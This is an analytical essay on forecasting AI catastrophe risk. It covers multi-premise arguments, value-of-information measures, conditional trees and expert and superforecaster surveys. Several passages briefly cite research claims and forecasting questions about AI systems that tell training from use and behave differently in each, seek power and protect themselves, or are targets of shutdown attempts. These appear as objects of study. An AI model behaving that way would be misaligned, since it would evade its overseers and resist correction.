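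A 2% forecast can be reasonable even if the event happens, so Trump's eventual victory is weak evidence against Silver's. The 25% chance it implied for a candidate who had survived four stages is harder to defend. Such a candidate is probably stronger than Silver had assumed, which should have raised the odds for the remaining two. Yudkowsky thinks people rarely make this adjustment fully when they only *imagine* the earlier stages going well. He adds that they overlook other routes to the same outcome and avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%. These errors allow a sceptic to lower the final probability simply by adding stages.

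Soares argued that if people put about 50% on each of *n* premises because that feels suitably modest, the final probability will be near 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the subject. Six premises give 1.6% and three give 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it resulted largely from the multi-premise format.

Carlsmith anticipated part of this objection and included a version with three premises. He gives 65% to the technology arriving, 35% to it being difficult to make safe, and 20% to catastrophe, which again comes to about 5%. The match isn't good evidence against the objection, because he tried to keep his probabilities consistent across the different versions. Estimates from someone seeing the argument for the first time would be a better test.

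He also rewrote the premises as reasons for optimism, which gave a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Soares replied that this changes only the wording, since humanity still needs just one of the six things to go right. Soares offered a chain in which humanity needs all of them: at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and researchers who take safety seriously and are competent at it. Someone trying to be modest might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, for a 22.5% chance of survival. The figures were only an illustration, but they show how much the estimate depends on whether catastrophe or survival is the outcome that requires every condition to hold.

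The two chains conflict less than they seem to. Carlsmith objected that humanity might survive without all three of Soares's conditions, for example if the problem were easy enough for a not very competent research community to solve. If the conditions are enough for survival but not necessary, 22.5% is only a minimum for the probability of survival, just as 5% is a minimum for the probability of catastrophe. A person could accept both chains and conclude only that the risk lies between 5% and 77.5%.

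Jeff Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics (freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them later) works. Of all his examples, Yudkowsky criticized this estimate most harshly, and Kaufman defended the method in a reply. He said his probabilities did assume success at the earlier steps, and that he had left out other routes because he found them much less likely. He wanted to see how the method had performed in more cases before anyone called it a fallacy. One reader, who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project's forecasting tournaments, recalled that the top forecasters used the method "all the time".

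Kaufman is right that the method is sound, since the multiplication rule is a theorem of probability. The errors come from the numbers people put into it. A simple check is to also ask people for the overall probability directly. One of Carlsmith's reviewers gave six probabilities that multiply to 44% but estimated the overall probability at 65%, partly to correct for this bias. The superforecasters' medians multiply to about 0.2%, while their median overall estimate was 1%. That gap is harder to interpret, because the product of the medians need not equal the median of each person's product.

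### Routes that the list leaves out

A chain also misses any catastrophe that skips one of its steps. Carlsmith notes, for example, that a company might accidentally deploy a dangerous system that didn't look attractive to deploy, or that researchers might build one out of curiosity without any strong incentive. He added a percentage point or two for such cases. In his replies to Soares, he doubted that they made up anything close to half of the risk from power-seeking AI. If he is right, a total of 5% would still be well below 10% after including them.

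Catastrophes without any AI power-seeking are a bigger omission. Carlsmith deliberately excludes people who misuse AI, for instance, so his total doesn't include the risk of terrorists using an AI-designed virus. One reviewer put the risk from power-seeking AI at 30% and the risk of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35–40%. If a newspaper quotes Carlsmith's total as his p(doom), the number is therefore probably too low.

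His deadline also excludes catastrophes after 2070. A world that reaches 2070 with powerful, poorly understood AI systems still under human control counts as a success, even if humans are likely to lose control in 2071. The same reviewer suggested thinking about how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, because that is harder than avoiding disaster until a given date.

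### One doubt that runs through every premise

The hardest error to notice arises when all the premises depend on the same unknown. Suppose a forecaster thinks governments and companies are equally likely to be good or bad at handling dangerous technology. Each of six premises has a 90% chance of being true if they are bad at it and a 40% chance if they are good at it.

The average for each premise is 65%, so it is tempting to calculate 0.65⁶, which is about 7.5%. But the forecaster should work out each case separately and then take the average:

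½ × 0.9⁶ + ½ × 0.4⁶ = ½ × 0.531 + ½ × 0.004 ≈ 0.27.

The correct answer is 27%, more than three times as high. Almost all of that 27% comes from the case where governments and companies are incompetent, in which catastrophe is slightly more likely than not.

A chain with the right conditional probabilities gives the same answer. If the first premise comes true, that is evidence of incompetence, so the forecaster should give the second about 75%, and the remaining four 82%, 86%, 88% and 89%. These rising numbers follow exactly from an even split between the two cases, but they look overconfident, and a cautious person might be tempted to reduce them.

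How much this matters for Carlsmith's argument depends on whether his premises share an unknown. In his exchange with Soares, he suggested that general incompetence and very fast AI progress might be shared unknowns, but he saw no obvious connection between how soon powerful AI arrives and how hard it is to make safe. One premise can also make another less likely. If a trillion dollars of damage frightens governments into action, premise 4 lowers the probability of premise 5, and a forecaster who ignored this would overestimate the combined probability.

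### An argument that uncertainty is reassuring

In 2022 the philanthropic Future Fund offered prizes for essays that changed its estimates of AI risk. One entrant, a health economist, argued that uncertainty about the premises was good news. The economist asked 42 people interested in AI risk to assign probabilities to a version of Carlsmith's premises, then simulated 5,000 forecasts by picking one person's answer to each question at random and multiplying the answers. About half of the forecasts were below 3%, and the essay's headline estimate was 1.6%.

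Multiplying the probabilities in a chain often gives a low total, because one very low answer can make the total very low and no high answer can offset it. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and adding an answer of 100% would leave that total unchanged.

The conclusion doesn't follow, though, partly because of how the essay summarised the forecasts. The 1.6% is a geometric mean of the odds, which gives very low forecasts a lot of influence. The ordinary average of the same forecasts was 9.65%, as a commenter pointed out. To see which of them someone should bet on, imagine a fair coin that decides which of two trick coins to toss next. One lands heads 1% of the time and the other 49%. The chance of heads is 25%, the ordinary average, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 9%. (Combining forecasts from different people raises further questions, and there the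 geometric mean has serious defenders.)

The random mixing also separates answers that together reflect one person's view of the world. If one respondent answers 90% to all six questions and another answers 40% to all six, the products of their own answers average 27%, but the forecasts made by mixing their answers average 7.5%. The author acknowledged that the method fails when the premises are correlated.

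Answers from Carlsmith's reviewers show that this matters in practice. Ten of them gave a figure for all six premises, including some figures that Soares made up on the spot. Multiplying each reviewer's own figures and averaging the ten totals gives 17%. Mixing the reviewers' answers at random before multiplying gives an average of 7.6%, less than half as much, even though none of the individual answers have changed.

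The essay also treats a range of opinions as if it were a range of possible worlds. If half of a group puts the risk at 1% and the other half puts it at 19%, this doesn't mean there is an even chance that we live in a world where the risk is 1%. Both halves may have the same evidence and interpret it differently. Even if there were two such worlds, someone who couldn't tell which one they lived in would still face a 10% risk.

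One of the essay's findings is still useful. Respondents who called themselves experts differed from the others mainly on whether humans could contain an AI system that was already gaining power. The experts put the chance of failure at about 75%, while the others put it at about 50%. This question is premise 5, on which Carlsmith's figure was eight times the superforecasters'.

### Separate questions and smaller claims

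A forecaster can also answer several questions without multiplying the probabilities together. In November 2020 the online forum LessWrong published a set of questions called "AGI Predictions" about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Readers gave separate probabilities for an existential catastrophe, for an arms race before AGI arrives and for one project gaining a decisive advantage over all others. The catastrophe estimate covers every route, so adding more questions can't lower it. But the answers don't show how much an arms race would raise a reader's estimate of catastrophe. Conditional trees are designed to show this by having forecasters estimate the probability of catastrophe again under each possible answer to another question.

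Asking separate questions about related claims is also a good way to check a chain, because comparing the answers can reveal possible inconsistencies. The superforecasters gave an 80% chance that Carlsmith's powerful planning systems would be feasible by 2070, but only a 40% chance of AGI by the same date. The definitions differ, so both answers could be right, but Carlsmith wondered whether the difference justified such a large gap.

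The argument can also be divided differently from Carlsmith's six premises. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, assumes that someone builds superhuman AI and then asks whether it would have goals of its own. This avoids any dispute about dates. It also treats the question of goals separately, whereas Carlsmith builds it into his definition of the systems, where a sceptic could easily miss it.

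Narrower claims are often easier to test. Carlsmith admits that his premises are too imprecise for a prediction market. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) matches them to narrower claims. One is that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can test this on existing models by checking whether a model can tell training from use and behaves differently in each, but they have no comparable test for whether humanity will be permanently disempowered.

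## Choosing near-term questions that bear on the long-term one

A test on today's AI models helps a forecaster only if the result would change their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, and the answers to many testable questions would not change it. In the data files of the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a sceptic with the alias Eve put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%. Eve gave a 15% chance to a future in which at least half of the ten costliest cyberattacks before 2030 rely on AI and a breach has killed or injured at least a hundred people. If that happened, Eve would still put the chance of extinction at 3%.

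People ask near-term questions because forecasts are usually less accurate over longer horizons, and because forecasts about 2100 can't be checked for decades. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes a proposal by Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock to write clusters of questions whose answers give early signs of which future is emerging.

### How far an answer would move one person

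In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues developed two measures for choosing near-term questions while working with a group of sceptics and a group of people worried about AI. They call the long-term question U and a candidate near-term question, or possible crux, C. The first measure, value of information (VOI), is how much one person expects to learn about U from the answer to C.

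It uses four probabilities: P(U), P(C), P(U|C), which is the person's probability for U if C happens, and P(U|¬C), the probability if C does not happen. They have to satisfy

P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + P(¬C) × P(U|¬C).

So a person's current belief must equal the average of the two beliefs they might hold after learning the answer, weighted by how likely each is. Someone who expects to be more worried whatever the answer is should be more worried already. Rosenberg and colleagues give two illustrative cases, and both pass this check.

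| | Worried person | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| P(U) now | 25% | 1% |
| P(C) | 20% | 20% |
| P(U) if C happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| P(U) if C does not happen | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Weighted average | 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25% | 0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% = 1% |

The worried person's crux and the sceptic's crux are both events that probably won't happen, but the first would be good news and the second would be bad.

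To measure the size of a move, Rosenberg and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new probability p and an old probability q, it is

KL(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This is the improvement that someone who now believes p should expect in their logarithmic score, compared with still forecasting q. (The logarithmic score is the log of the probability a forecaster gave to whatever happened.) VOI is the average of the two possible improvements:

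VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U|C)‖P(U)) + P(¬C) × KL(P(U|¬C)‖P(U)).

For the worried person, with logs to base 10, the steps are:

- If C happens: 0.062 log(0.062/0.25) + 0.938 log(0.938/0.75) = 0.0536
- If it doesn't: 0.297 log(0.297/0.25) + 0.703 log(0.703/0.75) = 0.0025
- VOI: 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.0127

That number means little until there is something to compare it with. The best possible crux would be an oracle that reveals whether the catastrophe happens, and its VOI equals the person's whole uncertainty about U, known as the entropy:

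Maximum VOI = −P(U) log P(U) − P(¬U) log P(¬U).

At 25%, the oracle's VOI is 0.2442. The crux's VOI is 0.0127, so its "percent of maximum" is 5.2%. For the sceptic, the two KL terms are 0.0076 and 0.0010, the VOI is 0.0023 and the maximum is 0.0243, which gives 9.5%. The base of the logarithm doesn't affect these percentages. Rosenberg and colleagues offer the two cases as rough equivalents of the median participant's most informative question, which scored 5.29% in the worried group and 9.53% among the sceptics.

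By percentage, the sceptic's crux therefore looks almost twice as good as the worried person's, although its VOI is less than a fifth as large. The percentage measures how much of a person's own doubt a question would settle, and the sceptic has little doubt to begin with. It doesn't measure whether the person would act differently. The worried person's probability could fall from 25% to 6.2%, which might well change their career plans or their vote. The sceptic's could rise only to 3.37%. Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. Someone who disagrees has reason to look at the raw probabilities too.

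People can also expect to change their minds only so much. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of learning something that would raise their estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. So a consistent sceptic should expect to stay sceptical, however good the questions are.

### How far an answer would narrow a disagreement

A question can matter a great deal to one person and not at all to another. The second measure, value of discrimination (VOD), covers pairs of people. It starts from the distance between two probabilities a and b,

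D(a, b) = KL(a‖b) + KL(b‖a),

which adds what each person would gain by adopting the other's forecast if the other were right. VOD is the distance now minus the distance they should expect once C is settled:

VOD = D now − [P\*(C) × D if C happens + P\*(¬C) × D if it does not].

Here P\*(C) is a compromise between their two probabilities for C, calculated from the geometric mean of their odds. A positive VOD means the answer should bring them closer together, and a negative VOD means it should move them further apart. Dividing VOD by the current distance between them gives the share of the disagreement that the question would resolve.

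Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with Alice and Bob, who disagree about AGI. Alice is 99% sure that it will arrive, and puts doom at 60% either way. Bob gives it a 1% chance, and puts doom at 60% if it comes and 0.4% if it does not, or 1% overall. Their distance is now 1.28. If AGI arrives it falls to zero, and if not it grows to 1.53. Alice's odds on AGI are 99 to 1 and Bob's are 1 to 99, so the compromise is 50%, and

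VOD = 1.28 − (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1.53) ≈ 0.5,

about 40% of their disagreement. The question has no VOI for Alice, whose estimate never moves, but for Bob it is worth about 42% of the maximum.

This result depends heavily on the compromise probability, since neither Alice nor Bob puts the chance of AGI near 50%. Using Alice's 99%, we would expect the question to remove nearly all of their disagreement. Using Bob's 1%, the expected distance would be 0.99 × 1.53, or 1.52, which is more than the present 1.28. Bob should therefore expect the question to increase their disagreement, even though the published measure counts it as a good convergent question. When two people disagree sharply about C itself, VOD is worth computing from each person's point of view as well.

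### Building trees with experts

These formulas can only rank questions someone has already thought of. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find better ones. Between May 2022 and October 2023, they interviewed 21 experts, most of them worried about AI, and three superforecasters. The long-term question was whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100.

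Each interview lasted about an hour. After giving an initial probability, the expert brainstormed events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by around 2030 and would raise that initial probability the most. The expert chose the best one and gave a new estimate assuming it happened. The interviewer then repeated the exercise for later dates, usually 2050 and 2070, so that the answers formed a path of increasingly serious warning signs. Anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions would receive $1,000.

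McCaslin and colleagues wrote the resolution criteria afterwards, since experts were not expected to, and ended up with 75 questions. One expert had imagined AI locking many people out of some important part of life. The finished question resolves yes if, by 2030, AI systems in any country do at least one of several things, such as keeping 1% of the population from a non-trivial part of their money for a year, or 5% of voting-age citizens from voting in a national election.

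Eight sceptical superforecasters then spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions. McCaslin and colleagues used these quick answers to help choose a shortlist, and the superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each question on it. Eleven worried experts each rated a few randomly chosen questions. The table shows the average percent of maximum for some of the questions.

| Question | Origin | Superforecasters | Worried experts |
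|---|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI kills over a million people and the world's response does not noticeably reduce the risk | Interviews | 6.3% | not asked |
| By 2030, AI shuts many people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | Interviews | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| By 2050, developers try to shut down an expensive AI system that has sought power | Interviews | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| By 2030, experts think an extinction-level pathogen is feasible and cheap | Interviews | 1.4% | 0.2% |
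| By 2070, no AI system is both generally capable and aligned | Interviews | 0.4% | 14.7% |
| By 2030, an AI passes the Turing test set for a well-known bet | Forecasting platforms | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| By 2040, machines match human intelligence | Forecasting platform | 0.1% | 4.2% |

McCaslin and colleagues compared the interview questions with ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 interview questions that the superforecasters rated were more informative than any of the ten. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average (p = .025). Among those resolving in 2050–2070, they were eleven times as informative, but with so few questions and forecasters, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = .10).

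The comparison is somewhat biased in favour of the interviews. The superforecasters who gave the final ratings had also helped to pick the shortlist from the 75, whereas the platform questions were chosen for their popularity, and people often forecast on a question because it is interesting. The result also comes only from sceptics. Worried experts rated only two platform questions, but one of those, on machines matching human intelligence, came third out of the 13 questions they saw. For that group, it isn't clear that an hour-long interview with an expert produces better questions than a search on Metaculus.

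Individual ratings also had a large influence. The question about people being locked out ranked first among the 2030 questions in both groups, but its 3.6% score among superforecasters depends mostly on one person, whose answers gave it 25% of the maximum value. The other seven averaged about 0.5%. That one forecaster gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their forecast on the long-term question from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. McCaslin and colleagues kept such answers in the average because one outlier among eight people may represent a real faction in a larger group. That is reasonable, but it means the ranking could look quite different with eight other people.

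The quick filter worked poorly for the worried experts. Five of the research team's colleagues and collaborators stood in for them at that stage, and their ratings of the 2030 questions ran strongly opposite to the experts' later judgments. A question about AI making purchases on its own, picked at random from the bottom half of the list as a check, ranked second among the experts' 2030 questions. So some of the best questions for these experts may be among the 62 or so they never saw.

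Interviewers also noticed that experts tended to propose dramatic events with a low probability. Suppose a forecaster is at 10% on the long-term question, and a disaster with a 1% chance of happening would move them to 60%. Asking about that disaster is worth about 2.4% of the maximum. Asking about a less dramatic development with a 40% chance, which would move them to 16% if it happens and 6% if it doesn't, is worth 4%. The disaster would still be the stronger warning if it happened, so a government deciding what to monitor may want both kinds of question.

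Questions that resolve later can also be more informative. The worried experts' questions for 2050–2070 averaged 5.9% of the maximum possible information, compared with 0.6% for those resolving by 2030. The superforecasters saw little difference between the two periods. For someone who shares the experts' views, the answers to the most informative questions may come too late to act on.

### Long lists and public question sets

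*AI safety forecasting questions*, a 2023 list on the forecaster Nuño Sempere's website, takes nearly the opposite approach. Open Philanthropy commissioned it to get more accurate models of AI progress, and it covers topics from chip factories and patents to militarisation and public opinion. It rates the questions from one to three stars for importance and sorts the three-star ones by what to do with them: put them in a forecasting tournament, make a rough estimate, start a longer research project, collect data, or give them to a forecasting group even though they may never resolve.

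The compilers assigned the stars by judgment, sometimes giving a short reason. For example, the question of when AI will first generate most of the design for 15% of new US patents gets three stars because reaching that point would be an early sign both that AI might design dangerous technology and that companies will want to use it widely. Nobody had to estimate how much an answer would change their probability of catastrophe. The advantage of a list this long is that it covers more than one expert would think of in an hour-long interview, and may include a question that turns out to matter for reasons nobody had in mind.

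Many of the questions rely on a "resolution council", a panel that would give its best estimate where no public statistic exists, such as the share of working hours that people spend overseeing AI. This allows questions on more topics, but a council can't supply missing knowledge. The list includes a question on how much extinction risk comes from the first training run ten times the size of GPT-4's, with a note that a council might know no more about it than the forecasters.

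The public can also forecast the most informative questions from the interviews. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) includes the question about extinction by 2100, four of the indicators and four "conditional pairs". In a conditional pair, people forecast the same event twice, once assuming the indicator happens and once assuming it doesn't. The pairs help locate disagreements, since two people may agree on how likely an indicator is but not on what it would mean. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* also suggests putting one's own probabilities into another person's whole set of questions.

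Software may now greatly reduce the work of producing such sets. McCaslin and colleagues needed more than 20 interviews and a team of question writers, and suggested that language models could do some of the work. *Paper-to-Forecast* (Hillebrandt, 2026) presents a 13-stage system in which AI agents turn research papers into yes-or-no questions, remove duplicates, review one another's work and forecast the answers. The system filters questions by importance, tractability, neglectedness and urgency. These are sensible criteria for choosing what to work on, but a question can meet all four without its answer changing a forecast for 2100. Filtering by VOI would also require conditional forecasts, which AI forecasters could supply in bulk if their conditional judgments prove reliable.

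### Easy to resolve, but uninformative

Rosenberg and colleagues found six questions that would not have changed the median person's view in either group. One was whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030. Official statistics would provide the answer, but many participants saw no clear link between growth and catastrophe, and some pointed out that growth had been that fast in the late 1990s without AI.

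A question on the right topic can still fail because its threshold is wrong. Both groups thought it important whether AI systems tend to seek resources and protect themselves whatever their goals are. Yet a question about whether at least four peer-reviewed papers would demonstrate this by 2030 also scored zero. One participant said it was "not very difficult to demonstrate", and another said the answer depended entirely on who was judging. A harder test, such as whether the behaviour appears outside the laboratory, might have been more informative.

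An impressive achievement can also be uninformative. In spring 2023, the median worried participant gave a 10% chance, and the median sceptic 20%, that by 2030 AI would solve one of a set of famous mathematical problems, including the Millennium Prize problems. The question scored only 0.29% of the maximum for the worried group and zero for the sceptics, so by their own account such a solution would hardly change their minds about catastrophe.

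The opposite danger is that a question resolves "yes" for a trivial reason. The question about AI shutting people out of their money comes with a note that British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019–20 over suspected financial crime, more than one for every hundred people in the country. If banks left such decisions to AI and the accounts stayed frozen for a year, the question might resolve "yes" even though people's lives had changed little. A forecaster who expects AI to be dangerous will probably picture something much worse than one who expects a technicality, and give a higher conditional probability.

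### Criteria that events overtake

Questions about AI age quickly. *AI safety forecasting questions* measures much of AI's progress against GPT-4 and against MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but warns that GPT-4 may have been trained on the test questions. One of its forecasting questions is whether progress on MMLU will stall for four years before reaching 100%. If the answer key contains even a few mistakes, a model that answers everything correctly will stall just below 100%, which will look like a slowdown in AI progress even if there isn't one.

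The organisations named in a question can also change. One question in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues depended on the findings of ARC Evals, a project that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and soon afterwards became METR. A longer version of the question added "or a project with similar objectives", so it can still be resolved if the organisation changes its name or closes. A definition can also be relative to the state of the field. *AI safety forecasting questions* defines a "leading lab" as one that has, within the past two years, done a training run within a factor of a hundred of the largest at the time, so the definition doesn't depend on which companies lead today.

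Even careful criteria can need clarifying. During the eight-week study, Rosenberg and colleagues twice had to clarify a question about AI disasters of increasing size. They first said that drones in the war in Ukraine did not count, because similar violence could have happened without AI. Six days later they also excluded falls in a company's share price. People who answered before these clarifications may have been forecasting a different event.

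### Conditional answers that don't add up

Suppose someone puts 5% on a catastrophe, 20% on a crux and 40% on a catastrophe if the crux happens. The crux and the catastrophe together then have a probability of 0.2 × 0.4, or 8%, which is more than the 5% for a catastrophe of any kind. Solving for the remaining case gives

P(U|¬C) = (0.05 − 0.08) / 0.8 = −3.75%,

which is impossible. McCaslin and colleagues report that their forecasters, practised as they were, often made this mistake at first. Their survey checked each answer and prompted for a revision, and the researchers followed up on any that still failed.

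Passing the check doesn't prove the answers are right. Rosenberg and colleagues asked only for the first three numbers and calculated the fourth, so participants may never have considered whether they believed it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *voivod*, a free software package for computing VOI and VOD, has separate functions for people who gave three probabilities and people who gave all four. Asking for the fourth takes longer but gives the forecaster a chance to notice a mistake.

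A group's median probabilities can be inconsistent even when each member's probabilities are consistent. The worried group's median probability that China and Taiwan would fight by 2030 was 30%. Its median probability of an AI catastrophe was 22% if they fought and 10% if they didn't. Weighted by the probability of a fight, those average to 13.6%, far below the group's overall median, which went from 25% to 20% during the study. The three medians can come from three different people, so it may be that nobody held that combination of views.

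Forecasters can interpret the same conditional question differently. If they are asked how likely a catastrophe is if the US regulates AI, they might lower their estimate because of what the regulations would do, or raise it because they think Congress would act only after something alarming. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants reasoned in the second way, which makes their answers useful as warning signs but poor evidence about whether a policy works. Worried experts became more pessimistic when asked to assume that there would be no capable, aligned AI system by 2070, but superforecasters became slightly more optimistic, perhaps because the superforecasters took this to mean that no AI that powerful would exist at all. Asking separately whether the technology exists and whether it is aligned would avoid this ambiguity.

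Cruxes also overlap, so their scores can't just be added together. McCaslin and colleagues therefore asked seven superforecasters about all sixteen combinations of four leading questions. The probabilities of the combinations had to sum to 100%, and the forecasters could see the overall risk their answers implied. On average, they put the risk 10.7 times as high if all four events happened and 0.3 times as high if none did. Two of the seven had roughly quadrupled their overall estimates since the main survey, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. None of the four questions was due to resolve before 2030, so the change came from other news or from thinking through the scenarios.

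## Choosing whom to ask: experts, superforecasters and the public

The answers to even a good question depend on who is asked. Domain experts know the subject, but many of them entered the field because AI excited or frightened them. Superforecasters have measured track records, but only on questions that resolved within months or a few years. Members of the public have no special knowledge, but pollsters can survey a representative sample of them, which isn't possible for AI experts because no complete list of them exists. Nobody has a track record on human extinction, so researchers can't simply choose the most accurate group. They can instead ask several groups the same question and see where the answers differ.

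### Four months of argument

The XPT did this in 2022 with 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Some of the experts specialised in AI and others in nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or existential risk in general. The tournament had four stages:

1. Each participant forecast alone.
2. Participants argued in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their forecasts.
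3. The organisers mixed the two groups, and the new teams argued again.
4. Each team read another team's written summary of the arguments, and everyone gave final forecasts.

The organisers rewarded persuasive written explanations as well as accuracy, which gave participants a reason to share information the others had missed. The table gives the final median forecasts for events before 2100. A catastrophe means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people remain.

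| Event before 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.1% | 12% | 6 |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

The eightfold gap over extinction from AI is the best-known result, but most of it is already there in the row above. Dividing each group's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure gives 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts. So the groups seem to have had fairly similar views on how likely an AI catastrophe is to finish everyone off, and to have disagreed mainly about whether one will happen. (The division is only rough, since both figures are medians.)

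The answers also varied widely around the medians. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of superforecasters' and AI experts' answers on extinction from AI ranged from one in a million or less to 37%. A participant's group was a weak predictor of their answer.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views. This would be puzzling if both sides were weighing the evidence carefully, since learning that an equally well-informed person disagrees should usually shift someone's view at least a little. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and that this became easier the longer it would be before events could prove them wrong. As support, they note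 that the participants most convinced of AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. These participants also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

Extreme long-range forecasts are weak evidence of bias, because anyone who expects dangerous AI systems to arrive in the 2040s should give a low probability for 2030 and a high one for 2100. Misjudging other people's forecasts is stronger evidence, because that question had a correct answer, which the participants got wrong. But the superforecasters didn't change their forecasts much either, and they weren't clearly more accurate than the experts on the short-run questions that have since been resolved.

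### A panel that returns to the same people

A tournament records opinion at one time, and a lot has happened in AI since 2022. LEAP began in 2025 and surveys the same people roughly once a month, on a different theme each time. It launched with about 340 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts include highly cited computer scientists, employees of AI companies, economists and policy researchers. Participants give written reasons as well as numbers.

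Wave 9 ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and dealt with catastrophic risk. The Forecasting Research Institute kept the XPT's threshold for a catastrophe, but asked forecasters to assume a particular speed of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans across mental and physical tasks. These are the median expert's probabilities of an AI-related catastrophe:

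| Deadline | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 | 0.92 points |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 | 4 points |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 | 8 points |

Even the 10% is lower than the 12% that the XPT's AI experts gave for 2100 without assuming rapid progress. The two projects recruited different kinds of expert, which is a likelier explanation for the gap than four years of fast progress having reassured people. The XPT relied heavily on people who study existential risk for a living, while LEAP's experts include many economists and computer scientists who don't. Expert forecasts can therefore differ considerably depending on who is recruited, even when the question is nearly the same.

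The institute summarises these results as a roughly fivefold increase in risk if progress is rapid. That is right for 2050 and 2100 but not for 2030, when the risk is 12.5 times as high. The higher ratio in 2030 is plausible because an AI system that can only assist human workers has few ways to kill 800 million people by then. By 2100 the slow scenario will have allowed another seventy years to build the same systems as the rapid one, so the ratio should be lower. The 2030 ratio is also sensitive to small changes in the forecasts, since a median of 0.2% in the slow scenario would have reduced it to five. The difference in percentage points also matters when deciding how much to worry, and it is smallest in 2030, when the ratio is largest.

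### What two conditional forecasts leave open

The forecasts in the table don't establish how much danger rapid progress causes, because a forecaster who learned that progress was rapid would also infer other things about the world.

Suppose that the leading countries are equally likely to cooperate on AI or to race. If they cooperate, there is a 20% chance of rapid progress and a 2% chance of catastrophe. If they race, there is an 80% chance of rapid progress and a 10% chance of catastrophe. Suppose also that, once we know whether they are racing, speed makes no difference to the risk. A forecaster told that progress was rapid should think a race is 80% likely, and one told that it was slow should think a race is 20% likely. So

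P(catastrophe given rapid progress) = 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%

P(catastrophe given slow progress) = 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%.

The risk is more than twice as high in the rapid case, but slowing AI down without ending the race would not reduce it. To measure the effect of speed itself, a forecaster would have to compare two worlds that differ only in speed, for example by imagining that a chip shortage unrelated to politics delays AI by ten years.

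Some of the difference in risk that LEAP's experts see between the two scenarios is probably causal. Optimists and pessimists on the panel both wrote that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. But the scenarios differ in what AI can do in 2030 as well as in how quickly it got there, and a forecaster may be reacting to either. Events won't settle the comparison either, because at most one of the two scenarios will come true, and the forecasts in at least one column of the table will never be scored.

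The institute also asked about catastrophes from any cause. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a 15% chance of one by 2100 and a 10% chance of an AI-related one, which leaves about five points for other causes. If progress is slow, the median expert puts the AI-related risk at 2% and attributes roughly 30% of the total risk to AI. That implies a total of about 7%, which again leaves about five points. Judging only by these medians, the experts don't seem to expect rapid AI progress to protect people much from nuclear war or natural pandemics. They may expect it to prevent some of those disasters and cause others that they would count as AI-related.

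### When superforecasters are the more worried group

The scepticism that superforecasters are known for in this debate depends on the size of the disaster. For an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050, the median superforecaster gave a probability of 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Assuming that such an event happens, both experts and superforecasters gave even odds that it will come by 2035. Multiplying these figures gives an overall chance of such an event by 2035 of about 35% for superforecasters and 31% for experts.

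The forecasters mostly had unspectacular disasters in mind. They most often mentioned errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, along with cyberattacks, and then military systems. They mentioned transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon less often. Someone thinking about power grids and software bugs could easily give 70% to this question and well under 1% to extinction. The superforecasters become the sceptics somewhere between 50 deaths and 800 million, so a researcher who wants to understand the disagreement could ask about several thresholds in between.

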